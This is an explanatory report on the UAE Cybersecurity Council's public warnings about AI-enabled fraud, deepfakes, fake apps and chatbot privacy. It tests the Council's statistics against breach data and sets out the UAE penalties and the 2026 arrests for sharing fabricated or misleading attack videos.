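# The UAE Cybersecurity Council's public warnings on deepfakes, AI fraud and misinformation

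## What is the UAE Cybersecurity Council, and how does it warn the public?

The UAE Cybersecurity Council is the federal body that sets cybersecurity policy in the United Arab Emirates. It also warns the public about online threats, largely through a campaign called Cyber Pulse. Many of its recent warnings concern the use of artificial intelligence to imitate voices, fabricate videos, and write scam messages without the spelling mistakes that used to expose them. Most of these warnings are now available only as text from the state-run Emirates News Agency (WAM), which newspapers and radio stations reprint or reword.

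The Cabinet approved the Council on 29 November 2020, according to Dubai Protocol's official notice, *Mohammed bin Rashid approves UAE Environment Policy, UAE Cybersecurity Council* (2020). The government's portal, u.ae, lists two aims for the Council: a comprehensive cybersecurity strategy and a secure national infrastructure. Its listed tasks, which don't include public awareness, are to help create a legal framework covering cybercrime, secure existing and emerging technologies, and establish a national plan for responding to cyber incidents. The UAE Government's Head of Cyber Security, Mohamed (also spelled Mohammed) Hamad Al Kuwaiti, chairs the Council.

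A few terms recur in the warnings. A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Voice cloning uses AI to imitate a particular person's voice from recordings, so that a fraudster on the phone can sound like the victim's brother or boss. Phishing, which is older and needs no AI, means posing as a trusted sender, such as a bank, in a message to obtain data, money or access. Multi-factor authentication stops a thief who has only the password from logging in, because it requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. With exactly two proofs, it is called two-factor authentication.

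### The campaigns called Cyber Pulse

At least four different things carry the name Cyber Pulse, and press reports often run them together.

The oldest is a national initiative, and sources disagree about when it began. ITU's *UAE Cyber Pulse*, the Council's own project entry at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, gives 2021. It describes a first phase run with the General Women's Union, a workshop for 50 women who would each go on to teach others. It also lists three components, one for employees' technical skills, one for executives and one for the general community, and the community component is itself called Cyber Pulse. But Al Khaleej's *الاتحاد النسائي و«الأمن السيبراني» يطلقان مبادرة توعية للمرأة والأسرة* (2022), a newspaper report from June, says the initiative began at the start of 2022 and the first 50 women started training that June.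 Both very likely describe the same workshop, since the number of women and the partner match. If so, the project probably began on paper in 2021 and the teaching started the following year.

The women's strand became a separate programme, Cyber Pulse for Women and Family. A second cohort followed in 2024 with a new track on artificial intelligence, and more than 30 organisations nominated trainees, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. Its training workshops opened that May (LatestLY, *GWU organises training workshops for second batch of Cyber Pulse Initiative*). At the cohort's graduation, the organisers launched an expansion plan called the "X50 Strategy" (Abu Dhabi Media Office, *Theyab bin Mohamed bin Zayed attends graduation ceremony of 2nd cohort*).

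The "second phase" of Cyber Pulse can mean two different things. On u.ae, it is the work with students, which follows a first phase with women and families. In Al Khaleej's report, both phases are part of the women's programme, in which the 50 women first train and then teach.

Two Council campaigns had names other than Cyber Pulse. The first marked Cybersecurity Awareness Month in October 2023, and Aletihad's *UAE launches cyber awareness campaign on Cybersecurity Awareness Month* (2023) mentioned Cyber Pulse as already under way. The Council launched the second, the National Campaign for Cybersecurity, in March 2024. It was to run weekly for a year, mainly on the Council's social media accounts, with advice on topics such as suspicious emails, strong passwords and software updates, according to Aletihad's *UAE Cyber Security Council launches 'National Campaign for Cybersecurity'* (2024).

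Most of the AI warnings come from the weekly Cyber Pulse campaign. In January 2026 WAM described it as "now in its second year". That count covers only the campaign's run on social media, so it is still correct if the programme dates from 2021. Aletihad's *UAE Cyber Security Council* (2025), from 24 August 2025, said the campaign was back "for its second consecutive year on social media", and Sharjah 24's *CSC* (2025) called it the "second edition" the same day. Four weeks later, Aletihad's *98% of attacks exploit human error, warns UAE Cyber Security Council* (2025) placed a new warning in the sixth week of a 52-week campaign. That puts the first week of the second run in mid-August 2025 and 11 January 2026 in about week 22.

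It is less clear when the first run started. A 52-week run that ended just before the second would have begun around August 2024. However, the Council may be counting the National Campaign, which started in March 2024, as the first year, since it was also a weekly social media campaign meant to last a year. Neither the March 2024 launch text nor the August 2025 reports connect the two, so this is a guess.

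The newest programme to use the Cyber Pulse name is the Cyber Pulse Academy for Women and Family, which the General Women's Union launched in July 2026 at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN forum. Aletihad's *General Women's Union launches 'Cyber Pulse Academy for Women and Family'* (2026) reported that it offers training in 13 subjects and that other countries join by official nomination. *Cyber Pulse Academy for Women and Families Launched to Promote Digital Safety* (2026), published on Mother of the Nation, the website of the Union's chairwoman, Sheikha Fatima bint Mubarak, traces the Academy to the earlier women's programme. Al Kuwaiti supplied a quotation for the launch, but the Academy is the Union's project, and the Union issues its announcements.

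It is also easy to confuse with an older "virtual academy". Al Hammadi's *UAE Cybersecurity Council issues warning over unverified apps* lists one as a feature of the Cyber Pulse campaign, with backing from the Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority (TDRA). That is more likely the TDRA's own digital academy. Al Khaleej reported in 2022 that the regulator had made it available to the initiative.

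### From the Council to the newspaper

The Council's message of 11 January 2026 about AI-driven fraud spread in a typical way. The Council issued it as that week's Cyber Pulse message, and the news agency WAM reported it. Aletihad published WAM's text, credited at the top, as *UAE Cybersecurity Council underscores importance of raising awareness of AI-driven fraud risks* (2026). The radio station Hit 96.7 then retold the story in its own words in *UAE cyber authority warns of rise in AI driven online scams*.

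The radio version is shorter and mostly faithful to WAM's text, but some of the wording differs. WAM said fraudsters use AI to frame scams as "urgent security requests", while the station said they write messages meant to create "urgency and panic". WAM also said AI-powered phishing contributed to more than 90 percent of digital breaches, where the station said it was "linked to" them. These differences don't badly mislead anyone, but a writer who quoted the station would be crediting the Council with a mention of panic that isn't in WAM's account.

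A September 2025 warning changed more as news outlets repeated it. It was about social engineering, which means tricking people instead of breaking into software. WAM reported the Council as saying that attackers use it in nearly 98 percent of cyberattacks. Nukta's *UAE Cyber Security Council says human error drives most cyberattacks* described social engineering as "driving" nearly 98 percent of them. That is a stronger claim, since a trick can play a part in an attack without being its main cause. Nukta credited WAM, but Ata's *UAE Cyber Council warns* opened with sentences almost identical to WAM's under a Gulf News reporter's byline, so a reader could easily take them for independent reporting. All three versions go back to one message, so they count as only one source for the 98 percent figure.

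Some news reports explicitly credit WAM. Gulf News' *UAE Cybersecurity Council warns of rising digital footprint risks* names WAM as the author of a June 2026 warning about the traces people leave online. In October 2026, the Arabic daily Emarat Al Youm published a Council statement about roughly 750,000 attempted attacks under a WAM byline, titled *مجلس الأمن السيبراني يعلن التصدي لنحو 750 ألف محاولة هجوم*.

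WAM mostly paraphrases the Council, with phrases like "the Council noted" and "CSC stressed", and quotes few of its words directly, so even a faithful copy of WAM's text is not quite the Council's wording. WAM also publishes in Arabic, so an English phrase may be a translation. The best source for the original wording is the post on the Council's own account. If that post can't be found, the next best source is a copy that names WAM, cited with its date and as WAM's report of what the Council said.

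The Council also writes technical advisories for organisations, which are a separate channel from Cyber Pulse. It issues these under its own name, so the problem does not arise with them. For example, the UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates* (2025) has a tracking number, is dated 13 August 2025, and covers Microsoft's fixes for 119 software vulnerabilities.

### The public as the first line of defence

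Al Kuwaiti has given much the same reason for these campaigns since at least July 2022, when he told an interviewer that society and individuals were the first line of defence against cyber threats, according to a summary in TRENDS Research and Advisory's *TRENDS Conversation 2*. "We need the people to be our first line of defence," he told Christou, in *'Seeing isn't believing any more'*, at the Dubai technology fair Gitex in October 2025. He reasoned that whoever clicks on the link or looks at the deepfake has to know enough to recognise that it could do harm. "Our first line of defence is still the community," he said at the GISEC cybersecurity conference in September 2026, as reported by Iqbal in *UAE's first line of cyber defence is 'the community,' says Al Kuwaiti*. Iqbal also reports that Al Kuwaiti told the Arab Media Summit that more than 85 percent of cyber threats begin with a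 wrong or unintended click by an ordinary user.

The council asks people to stop trusting what they see and hear, check requests through an official channel before acting on them, switch on multi-factor authentication and report what they find. In the 2022 interview, Al Kuwaiti also spoke of "Cyber National Loyalty", a duty on citizens and foreign residents to secure themselves, then their families, and through them the country's digital territory.

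Knowing where attacks begin is not enough to show who needs training. If the 85 percent figure is right, something should be done about clicks, but education is only one option. A phone company or a bank can block the message before anyone sees it, or a login can be designed so that the click does little damage. Multi-factor authentication, which the Council itself recommends, is partly a defence of the second kind, because it can still protect an account after its owner has been fooled into giving up the password.

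AI widens the gap. The January 2026 message warned that fraudsters now use it to remove the usual warning signs. As fakes improve, knowing what to look for helps less, but it still helps to check elsewhere, by ringing the relative back or opening the bank's own app. Al Kuwaiti's remark to Christou that seeing is no longer believing fits this reading better than the hope that the public will learn to spot deepfakes by looking harder.

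The slogan holds up best for fraud, where the criminal usually needs somebody to cooperate. Other attacks don't require the victim to click on anything. Christou's article cites a count by the security company NetScout of 3,477 attempts in the first half of 2025 to knock UAE services offline by flooding them with traffic, which an alert customer can do nothing to stop. Al Kuwaiti does not claim that public alertness can stop such attacks. At GISEC he listed governance, policy and partnerships among the pillars of the country's cybersecurity, and at the Academy's launch he argued that technical tools cannot do the job alone.

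### Other bodies that issue warnings

Several other UAE authorities publish similar advice, and writers sometimes credit it to the Council. The Dubai Electronic Security Center, which oversees information security in Dubai's government, ran an anti-fraud campaign in October 2026 called "La Tinghash" ("don't get played" in the campaign's web address). Its main character was an Emirati grandmother whom no swindler can fool, and it covered voices, images and documents manipulated with AI, according to Al Bayan's *مركز دبي للأمن الإلكتروني يطلق حملة "لا تنغش"* (2026). Abu Dhabi Police have a long-running campaign against phishing links, fake prizes and similar frauds, which has reached at least its sixth edition, according to Dubai Eye 103.8's *Abu Dhabi Police launch 'Be Cautious' cybersecurity campaign*. The central bank started another campaign in October 2025, partly with other Gulf central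 banks, according to its announcement, *CBUAE launches a national initiative to raise awareness about cybersecurity* (2025).

Dubai Police have warned the public about online blackmail since at least 2016, when they ran a campaign with the TDRA that is still described on u.ae. The national computer emergency response team, aeCERT, has an online safety adviser called Salim. Individual ministries and the UAE Media Council, the federal media regulator, also issue alerts. The Media Council is easily confused with the Cybersecurity Council when a headline shortens either name to "the Council".

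## What has the Council said about AI scams, fake apps and chatbots, and is the advice sound?

Between August 2025 and August 2026, the Council issued warnings about AI-assisted fraud, fake apps, and AI tools that quietly collect personal data. Its most useful advice is to check a suspicious request through a second channel, which works however convincing the fake is. But the Council gives no sources for its most repeated statistics, and the main one is far from the figures in the largest breach studies. It also tells people to look for spelling mistakes, even though it warns that AI has removed the usual mistakes.

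### The warnings about AI fraud

The Council posted five steps against AI fraud on social media in December 2025. Ata, in *AI is making online scams harder to spot, UAE cyber watchdog says*, listed them roughly as follows:

1. Pause and assess the message.
2. Don't click on links or respond immediately.
3. Review the details carefully.
4. Watch for spelling or language errors.
5. Verify the information through a trusted second channel, preferably an official one.

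The Council also recommended two-factor authentication and antivirus software. Gulf Today included both in its 15 December list of "five methods", which therefore has seven items.

The Cyber Pulse message of 11 January 2026 gave more detail on how the fraud works. According to WAM's text in Aletihad, criminals can use AI to imitate voices, alter logos to look official, and create links that seem trustworthy, all in seconds. The Council added that products advertised on social media may look perfect because AI generated the pictures.

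A fraudster can make a cloned voice say anything. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US non-profit, says cloning a voice takes 15 seconds of audio or less, which a public video of a birthday speech would easily supply. In phishing, AI helps mostly with the writing, so a gang with poor Arabic or English can now send fluent messages in both. The messages link to a copy of a bank's login page that records whatever the victim types.

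### The 90 percent figures

The Council's warnings include two versions of one statistic that aren't interchangeable. In Ata's article, the Council says more than 90 percent of cyber breaches begin with phishing. In the January message, it says AI-powered phishing "contributes to" more than 90 percent of breaches. The January version covers only phishing done with AI, but it also counts breaches where phishing played some part without starting them.

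Al Jundi's *UAE Cybersecurity Council* went further still, describing 90 percent of breaches as "AI-Driven" in its headline. The Council names no source for either of its versions. My best guess is that somebody took a general statistic about phishing and added AI to fit the theme of the week, but nothing in the published texts confirms that.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) gives very different numbers. The US telecoms company's annual report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, nearly all from the year to October 2025. Excluding breaches that insiders caused through error or misuse, 16 percent began with phishing and another 6 percent with pretexting, in which the fraudster deceives someone in a live exchange, often by phone. Software flaws accounted for 31 percent and stolen login details for 13 percent. Attributing every stolen login to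 an earlier phishing message, which is far too generous, would bring the total for phishing and pretexting to only 35 percent. Including the insider breaches would lower phishing's share further.

Phishing is more common in Verizon's region of Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Attackers there used deception in 27 percent of breaches and phishing in 84 percent of those, or about 23 percent of all breaches there. The Council's September 2025 figure of nearly 98 percent for social engineering looks just as hard to support. Verizon found that people unintentionally contributed in some way to 62 percent of breaches, although it counts only successful breaches and the Council's figure refers to attacks.

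The Council made its claim about breaches, and its figure for them is much too high. Phishing may well matter more to individuals, who are the main audience for Cyber Pulse, but Verizon studies organisations and leaves out fraud against individuals.

Verizon also looked at what AI had changed, using data from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, on 793 malicious users Anthropic had taken action against. Phishing made up 44 percent of the break-in methods for which they sought AI help. Yet phishing's share of breaches has barely changed in the past few years. Verizon suggests that better English may not be enough to fool more employees, and that AI could be raising the success rate against individuals without this showing up in Verizon's data. AI models have improved since October 2025, so phishing's share of breaches may have risen, but it would have to grow more than fivefold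 to reach 90 percent.

### What multi-factor authentication can stop

In both December and January, the Council said that this kind of login prevents more than 90 percent of fraud attempts, again without citing a source. The number is plausible for one type of fraud, in which a thief tries to log in with a stolen password.

It is much less plausible for fraud in general, because many frauds don't involve breaking into an account. For example, a woman who believes her brother is in trouble might open her own banking app, pass every security check and send the money. The second check can confirm that she is the account holder, but not that the story she heard is true.

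Criminals can sometimes get past the second check as well. Verizon's timeline for February 2025 includes a phishing campaign against Microsoft 365 accounts that abused device codes, the short codes people use to sign in on a television or another device without a keyboard. A victim who enters the attacker's code on the real login page signs the attacker in. Verizon still urges organisations to adopt multi-factor authentication, since attackers misused login details at some point in 39 percent of breaches. The Council is right to recommend it too, but someone who takes the 90 percent figure literally may feel protected during a phone call, when multi-factor authentication offers almost no protection.

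### Can people spot the fakes?

In its January message, the Council warned that AI lets fraudsters remove common warning signs, but then advised people to check suspicious messages for spelling or linguistic errors. The tip is still of some use, since not every criminal uses AI and a bank message full of mistakes is probably fake. But a message without mistakes could come from anyone, and people who have learned to look for errors may trust it more than they should. Verizon's report jokes in a footnote that people should now check for em dashes, which are associated with AI writing, instead of typos.

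Checking a link with the government's Stay Safe site is better than just looking at it closely. The site, which is on the Council's own web domain, checks a pasted link against several sources. *Safeguarding yourself from AI-generated Fake Ads*, from the bank ADCB, recommends the site but cautions that new or well-hidden scams can get through. A warning from the site is therefore more informative than an all-clear.

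Fake voices are harder to detect. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) describes two listening experiments. In the first, participants each heard 44 pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some voices were artificial. They took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80 percent of the time. In the second, participants classified single clips as real or AI-generated. They recognised the AI voices as artificial only about 60 percent of the time, when guessing would have been right half the time because half the clips were AI-generated.

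The people in the second experiment knew they were listening for fakes, unlike a person answering the phone. A mother may be better at recognising her son than participants were at judging strangers, but relying on that would be unwise given a bad line, a caller in tears, and two more years of progress in voice cloning. The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) cites a similar range for deepfakes generally, with people identifying them 55 to 60 percent of the time.

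The evidence on phishing is less direct. Companies often send their own staff simulated scams to see who clicks. Verizon found a median click rate of 1.4 percent across 8,395 email campaigns, and about 2 percent across only 35 campaigns by text message or phone. Verizon doesn't separate AI-written messages from others, so these rates don't show how well people recognise AI writing. They do suggest that scams by phone deserve at least as much attention as scams by email.

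### A call in a brother's voice

Suppose a woman in Sharjah gets a call from an unknown number, and the caller sounds like her brother. He says he has crashed a car, his phone is broken, and he needs 20,000 dirhams within half an hour.

The Council's first step, pausing, helps because the fraud depends on hurry. There is no link to avoid, but the advice not to respond immediately still applies, and the simplest way to follow it is to hang up. Reviewing the details might help if the caller wants the money sent to a stranger's account. The unfamiliar number is a weaker warning sign, since the story about the broken phone already explains it. Spelling and antivirus software are irrelevant. Two-factor authentication matters only if the caller asks her to read out a code, which she should refuse to do.

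At the fifth step, she rings her brother on the number she has saved. If he answers from his desk, she knows the call was a fraud. If he doesn't answer, she can try his wife or a colleague. The official channels the Council prefers are of little use in a family emergency, unless the caller names a hospital or police station, whose number she can look up and ring.

So nearly all the protection comes from pausing and verifying, and the steps in between apply mostly to written messages. Verizon similarly distinguishes phishing, where the criminal sends something and waits, from pretexting, where the criminal is there to answer objections, and argues that the two need different training. For phone calls, the Council could shorten its advice to hanging up and calling back on a number you already have.

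In September 2026, Dubai's cyber chief recommended another defence, agreeing on "safe words" with family and friends, according to The National's *Dubai cyber chief urges public to be vigilant over AI-powered deepfake threat* (2026). *Cybersecurity top tips*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, contains the same advice. The woman asks the caller for the word and sends nothing if he can't give it, so she doesn't have to judge the voice. This works even if her brother's phone really is broken and she can't call him back.

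The drawback is that the family has to agree on the code word beforehand and remember it under stress, and a real brother who has just had an accident may forget it. A fraudster could also ring him first in his sister's voice and ask for the word, so the person who receives a call should always be the one to ask for it and should never volunteer it. If the caller gets the word wrong, the recipient should still call back, because the caller could be a fraudster or a real relative who has forgotten it.

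Families without a safe word can ask a personal question. A speaker quoted in Khaleej Times' *UAE* suggested asking what the relative had for dinner last night. This takes no preparation, but the answer may be on Instagram. Bushra Al Balooshi of the Dubai Electronic Security Center told Emarat Al Youm in November 2026 that some fraudsters study a victim's work, interests and relationships before making contact. It is therefore better to ask about a shared memory that nobody has posted online than about a pet's name or a recent holiday.

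### Fake apps

In August 2025, the Council warned that unverified apps of every kind could lead to surveillance or give strangers access to photos and conversations, Al Hammadi reported. Phones normally require an app to get permission before it uses the camera, microphone or contacts, so a malicious app often gets access because the user taps "allow" without thinking. The Council advised people to download only from official stores, limit these permissions and check them regularly. In June 2026, it repeated much of this and warned that some untrusted apps record calls or use the camera and microphone without the user's knowledge, according to Gulf News.

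On 14 March 2026 the Council warned about apps that copy real ones, as WAM reported in Aletihad's *Cyber Security Council warns against downloading, using fake applications* (2026). A fake banking app can show a familiar logo and login screen and pass the user's password to a criminal. The Council told users to check the developer's name, look for small differences in the logo, and be suspicious of repetitive reviews, a poor update history, or a simple app that requests access to photos or location. Checking these requests is more reliable than checking the logo or reviews, because AI can copy a logo exactly and write varied reviews, but a simple app still has no good reason to request the user's contacts.

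The Council also advised extortion victims not to send more images or documents and not to pay, because payment may invite further demands. Al Kuwaiti has described how fraudsters targeted a 67-year-old retired man through social media (Al Hammadi, *Cyber fraud on the rise in UAE*).

In its March message, the Council gave several figures without naming their sources. It said that more than 85 percent of fake apps impersonate well-known ones. The meaning of this figure depends heavily on what counts as fake. If a fake app is an imitation of a real one, the share should be close to 100 percent, but 85 percent would be a striking finding if the term covers any malicious app. Under either definition, the figure doesn't measure how likely a person is to come across a fake app. The Council also said that 73 percent of institutions in 2025 faced fraud involving fake apps "or other malicious digital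 tools", a category that could include almost any digital fraud.

The remaining figure is more useful. More than 200 fake apps on Google Play, an official store, reached over 40 million downloads in one year before their removal. Official stores remove malicious apps when they find them, so downloading from them is still sensible. But by the Council's own figures it isn't enough, and the checks on developers and permissions matter there too.

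Neither of these alerts is specifically about AI apps. The March message involves AI because fraudsters may promote a fake app with deepfake video or audio. Al Kuwaiti came closer to the subject in April 2025, during a craze for apps that turned selfies into drawings in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. But he warned about unofficial or unverified apps in general, according to The Daily Ittefaq's *UAE raises alarm over AI photo apps* (2025).

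### AI tools and chatbots

The Council's August 2026 warning was directly about AI tools. Khaleej Times reported it on 28 August, and the technology site tbreak summarised that report. The Council said that some AI tools found through online searches are unsafe, and that some may exist to collect personal information without the user's knowledge. It advised users to check that a service is reliable and to refuse unnecessary access to the camera. tbreak's summary also lists information that users should never give AI tools: banking information, medical records, and identity documents such as passports, Emirates IDs and driving licences.

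This advice covers two risks. One is a fraudulent tool whose operator wants to misuse the passport scan, and checking the service's reputation helps with that. The other is that legitimate chatbots also receive, and often keep, what people give them.

Western University's *Conversational AI is a privacy trap that's easy to ignore* (2026) explains that prompts and attached documents are encrypted on their way to the provider. The provider still has to process their contents, and may then store the conversation and use it to train later models. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada warns that a chatbot could disclose what it has learned about one person to other users. Anyone who breaks into a user's account can also read the stored conversations.

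Where the service allows it, users can reduce these risks by deleting their chat history or switching off the use of their data for training, but neither step undoes training that has already happened. Not uploading the document at all is safer, especially if it is a passport or similar document, which is much harder to replace than a password. A user who only wants a chatbot to explain a letter from a bank can remove the name and account number first.

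The published warnings focus more on what could go wrong than on how often it does. In an earlier interview, a Dubai Police official gave similar advice about ChatGPT but said the force had received no reports of misuse so far (Ali, *Dubai Police warns against sharing personal data with ChatGPT, other AI chats*). The evidence that people share sensitive material is stronger. Verizon found that employees' use of unapproved AI services had become the third most common non-malicious insider action in its data on leaks, and that employees submitted source code most often. The UAE's labour ministry, not the Council, issued the warning that addresses this problem most directly. In November 2026, it told employees not to put confidential work data into public AI tools (Ata, *Using AI at work?*).

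## What has the Council said about sharing fabricated media, and what penalties apply?

The Council asks people not to repost videos or recordings they doubt, and to check anything involving a public figure or national institution with an official source. It has said very little about punishment. Its November 2025 warning on deepfakes mentioned the "strict penalties" in the 2021 cybercrime law but gave no amounts. The figures in press reports come from the law, the media regulator's rules, or the prosecutors and police who arrested people for posting footage of the Iranian attacks in 2026.

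### From deepfakes to "the only reference"

The Council issued the deepfake warning on Friday 7 November 2025. According to WAM's text in Sharjah 24's *UAE Cybersecurity Council issues warning on deepfake content* (2025), the Council said AI can now accurately reproduce real people's voices and appearances, which makes false information easy to spread. It asked the public not to repost unverified material, and to check content linked to public figures or institutions through trusted and official sources.

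The advice resembles the Council's advice on phone scams, but its aim is partly different. The Council said that awareness of deepfakes helps protect the reputation of national symbols and official institutions, and WAM's text mentions fraud only at the end, in a passage about the law. People have an obvious reason to check a strange request for money, but they usually lose nothing by sharing a fake video of a minister. The Council is asking them to be careful for the minister's sake, so it makes sense that this warning mentions penalties.

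The Council later posted a shorter statement on X, advising people to "pause, verify and avoid sharing untrusted content". It warned that fraudsters use manipulated video, images and audio for financial scams, identity theft and attacks on personal reputations. Ata's account of the statement in *UAE warns of rising risks as AI fuels digital deception* does not mention national symbols or the law. The post probably dates from January 2026. The article says only that it appeared on a Friday, but the article's number on the Gulf News website suggests late January, which would mean the 23rd or the 30th. Confirming the date would require the original post.

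On 4 March 2026, four days after Iran began attacking the UAE, the Council told residents to disregard rumours and "manipulated or out-of-context" content, including videos cut up or taken out of chronological order. "The official source is the only reference," it said, according to Emirates 24/7's *UAE Cyber Security Council warns against digital misinformation manipulated content* (2026). This wording excludes even a good newspaper, which could have counted among the "trusted" sources that the Council had also recommended in November.

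Al Kuwaiti told the Arab Media Summit in Dubai that misinformation should "stop at you", according to Ibrahim in *UAE harnesses AI to combat cybercrimes and misinformation*.

### Where does the Dh500,000 fine come from?

A radio report on the November warning said that offenders could face prison and fines of up to Dh500,000. Neither WAM's text nor Ata's nearly identical version, *UAE cybersecurity council warns against deepfakes*, includes that amount. The radio report doesn't quite attribute it to the Council either, but gives it in a separate sentence after mentioning the Council's reminder that penalties exist. Most likely, someone at the station looked up the law and added the amount.

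The UAE government's *Federal Decree-Law No. (34) of 2021 On Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes* (2021) sets a maximum fine of Dh500,000 for well over a dozen offences, including some kinds of hacking and promoting gambling. Three of them could apply to a deepfake: mocking the state or its public figures (Article 25), insulting or defaming someone online (Article 43), and altering a recording or picture to defame someone (Article 44). Article 44 is the closest match. The law sets no maximum fine for spreading false news, and the maximum for online fraud is Dh1 million.

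The figure also appears in the media regulator's rules. The National's *UAE issues warning over AI deepfake threats* reported both the Cybersecurity Council's message and an earlier warning from the UAE Media Council, and attributed the mention of fines to the Media Council. Aletihad's *UAE Media Council warns against misuse of AI in harmful content* (2025) dates the earlier warning to 25 September 2025. In that warning, the Media Council said that using AI to depict national symbols or public figures without official approval breaks media content standards. Even an obviously artificial video of a public figure would therefore need approval, so the rule covers more than deception.

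The UAE government's *Cabinet Resolution No. (42) of 2025* (2025) sets the fines, with four levels of severity for each violation. Disrespecting the state's system of government or its symbols carries a fine of Dh50,000 to Dh500,000. The fine is Dh10,000 to Dh100,000 for publishing false news or material falsely attributed to someone, and Dh10,000 to Dh80,000 for spreading rumours. The regulator can double a fine if the offender repeats the violation within a year. The resolution doesn't list unapproved AI depictions as a separate violation, so the regulator would presumably have to treat them as one of the listed violations.

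A Media Council committee can impose these administrative fines without a criminal trial, and the resolution contains no prison terms. The radio report also mentioned prison, so its figure more likely came from the 2021 law. Either way, it would be inaccurate to quote Dh500,000 as the Cybersecurity Council's own warning.

### What the 2021 law forbids

The law mentions neither deepfakes nor artificial intelligence, so prosecutors have to use its general offences. These are the most relevant, with the media rule on false news included for comparison.

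| Provision | Conduct | Prison | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 52, clause 1 | Spreading or resharing false news or rumours | At least 1 year | And at least Dh100,000 |
| Article 52, clause 2 | The same in a crisis, or where it stirs up opinion against the authorities | At least 2 years | And at least Dh200,000 |
| Article 44, last paragraph | Altering a recording, photo or scene in order to defame or insult someone | At least 1 year | And/or Dh250,000 to Dh500,000 |
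| Article 40 | Obtaining property, a benefit or a document through online deception or impersonation | At least 1 year | And/or Dh250,000 to Dh1 million |
| Article 25 | Publishing material in order to mock or damage the reputation of the state or its public figures | Up to 5 years | And up to Dh500,000 |
| Cabinet Resolution 42 | Publishing false news or falsely attributed material | None | Dh10,000 to Dh100,000 |

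Voice-cloning fraud fits best under Article 40, because the caller impersonates someone to get money. A fake video meant to humiliate a colleague falls under Article 44. Most of the public warnings about misinformation concern Article 52.

The fines of Dh100,000 and Dh200,000 under Article 52 are minimums, so reports that someone faces "up to" those amounts are wrong. The mistake is easy to make because Dh100,000 is the maximum fine for false news under the media rules. Headlines also add to the confusion. Khaleej Times' *UAE arrests over misleading posts* (2026) has "Dh200,000 fines explained" at the top, and specifies only in the body that the fine is "no less than" that amount.

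Article 52 applies to anyone who uses the internet or a device to announce, circulate or recirculate false news, "misleading or erroneous" reports, or reports "contrary to what has been announced officially". The article lists this last category separately from false reports, so on a plain reading a true report could break the law if it contradicted an official announcement. The article also lists harms such as provoking public opinion, spreading terror and damaging the economy. It isn't clear from the English translation whether one of these harms must be likely for every kind of report, or only for the "provocative advertisements" mentioned just before them.

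Article 1 defines "false data" as rumours and data that are false or misleading "in whole or in part", either in themselves or in the context where they appear. Data includes images, videos and sounds, so a genuine video of a fire in another country becomes false data when someone captions it "Dubai, tonight".

Article 52 also does not mention intention, whereas Article 44 requires an intention to defame or insult. A court might still require some kind of intent under general criminal law, and in March 2026 the Attorney-General, Hamad Saif Al Shamsi, described the offence as the "deliberate" spreading of misinformation. A person who shared a fake in good faith could rely on that, but the article does not explicitly protect them.

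These provisions appear unchanged since the law took effect in January 2022. Its published amendment, the UAE government's *قانون اتحادي رقم (5) لسنة 2024* (2024), replaced only Article 21, on promoting terrorist groups.

### Forwarding a clip of a missile strike

Suppose that in March 2026 a man in Dubai receives an AI-generated video of a missile hitting a hotel. He believes it is real, forwards it to a group of colleagues and tells them to avoid the area.

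He didn't make the video, but Article 52 also covers recirculating it. On 28 February, the first day of the attacks, the Public Prosecution warned that people who repost false content could be liable even if they hadn't created it, Khaleej Times reported. The video is plainly false, and it could frighten people. His best argument is that he thought it was real and wanted to keep his colleagues safe. He could also argue that he sent it to a private group, but that is weaker because Article 52 makes no exception for private messages.

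It is unclear which minimum penalty applies to videos of the missile attacks on the country. The attacks are surely a crisis or an emergency, so the higher minimum of two years in prison and a Dh200,000 fine should apply. Dubai Police cited the Dh200,000 minimum in a post on 11 March, but three days later the Attorney-General cited one year and Dh100,000 when he announced arrests over videos of the same attacks.

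The man might also avoid a trial by settling. Article 67 allows prosecutors to accept a settlement before they send an Article 52 case to court, for at least half the minimum fine, which would be Dh50,000 or Dh100,000 depending on the clause. Once the case has reached court, the settlement must be at least double the minimum fine, which would be Dh200,000 or Dh400,000. A settlement ends the criminal case, but the authorities don't have to accept one. Article 71 classes spreading false news as a crime against state security, alongside hacking government systems.

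If he had followed the Council's advice by looking for an official announcement and, finding none, keeping the video to himself, he would have had no case to answer. In this example his colleagues would have missed only a false warning, but the choice is much harder when the video is real.

### The arrests of March 2026

On 6 March the Attorney-General warned people against photographing incident sites and damage or sharing images of them (WAM, in Aletihad's *UAE Attorney-General warns against sharing incident site images, misleading digital content*, 2026). He said such images could cause panic and give a false impression of conditions in the country. He also said that making or publishing fabricated clips to mislead the public was a crime, and that prosecutors would act "without leniency" (Gulf News, *UAE warns against filming missile debris, sharing AI attack videos*).

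A week later, on 14 March, WAM announced the first ten arrests in a statement that Aletihad's *UAE Attorney-General orders arrest of 10 defendants for expedited trial* (2026) reproduces. WAM accused the defendants of publishing "misleading, fabricated content", but some of the videos it described were real footage of air defences intercepting attacks. Others were AI-made scenes of explosions and burning landmarks, or showed foreign incidents that the defendants had presented as happening in the UAE. WAM said that publishing such clips, "whether real or fabricated", could affect public security and reveal information about the country's defences.

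A day later the Attorney-General ordered the arrest of 25 more people, in three groups, according to Aletihad's *Attorney-General orders arrest of 25 defendants of various nationalities for expedited trial* (2026). The first group had shared authentic videos of interceptions, their aftermath or people watching them, and had added commentary and sound effects that suggested attacks were under way. The second had posted old footage from abroad or AI-made scenes, some with national flags or dates to make them convincing. The third had praised a hostile state and its leaders. WAM didn't give the size of each group, so it isn't known how many of the 35 defendants were accused of using AI, and calling them all "deepfake arrests" would be wrong.

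Abu Dhabi Police made many more arrests for filming attack sites and posting inaccurate information. Khaleej Times put the number at 45 by 16 March. Aletihad's *Abu Dhabi Police arrest 109 individuals for filming incidents* (2026) reported 109 on 20 March, and the figure was 375 by April. These may be running totals, so adding them could count the same people more than once.

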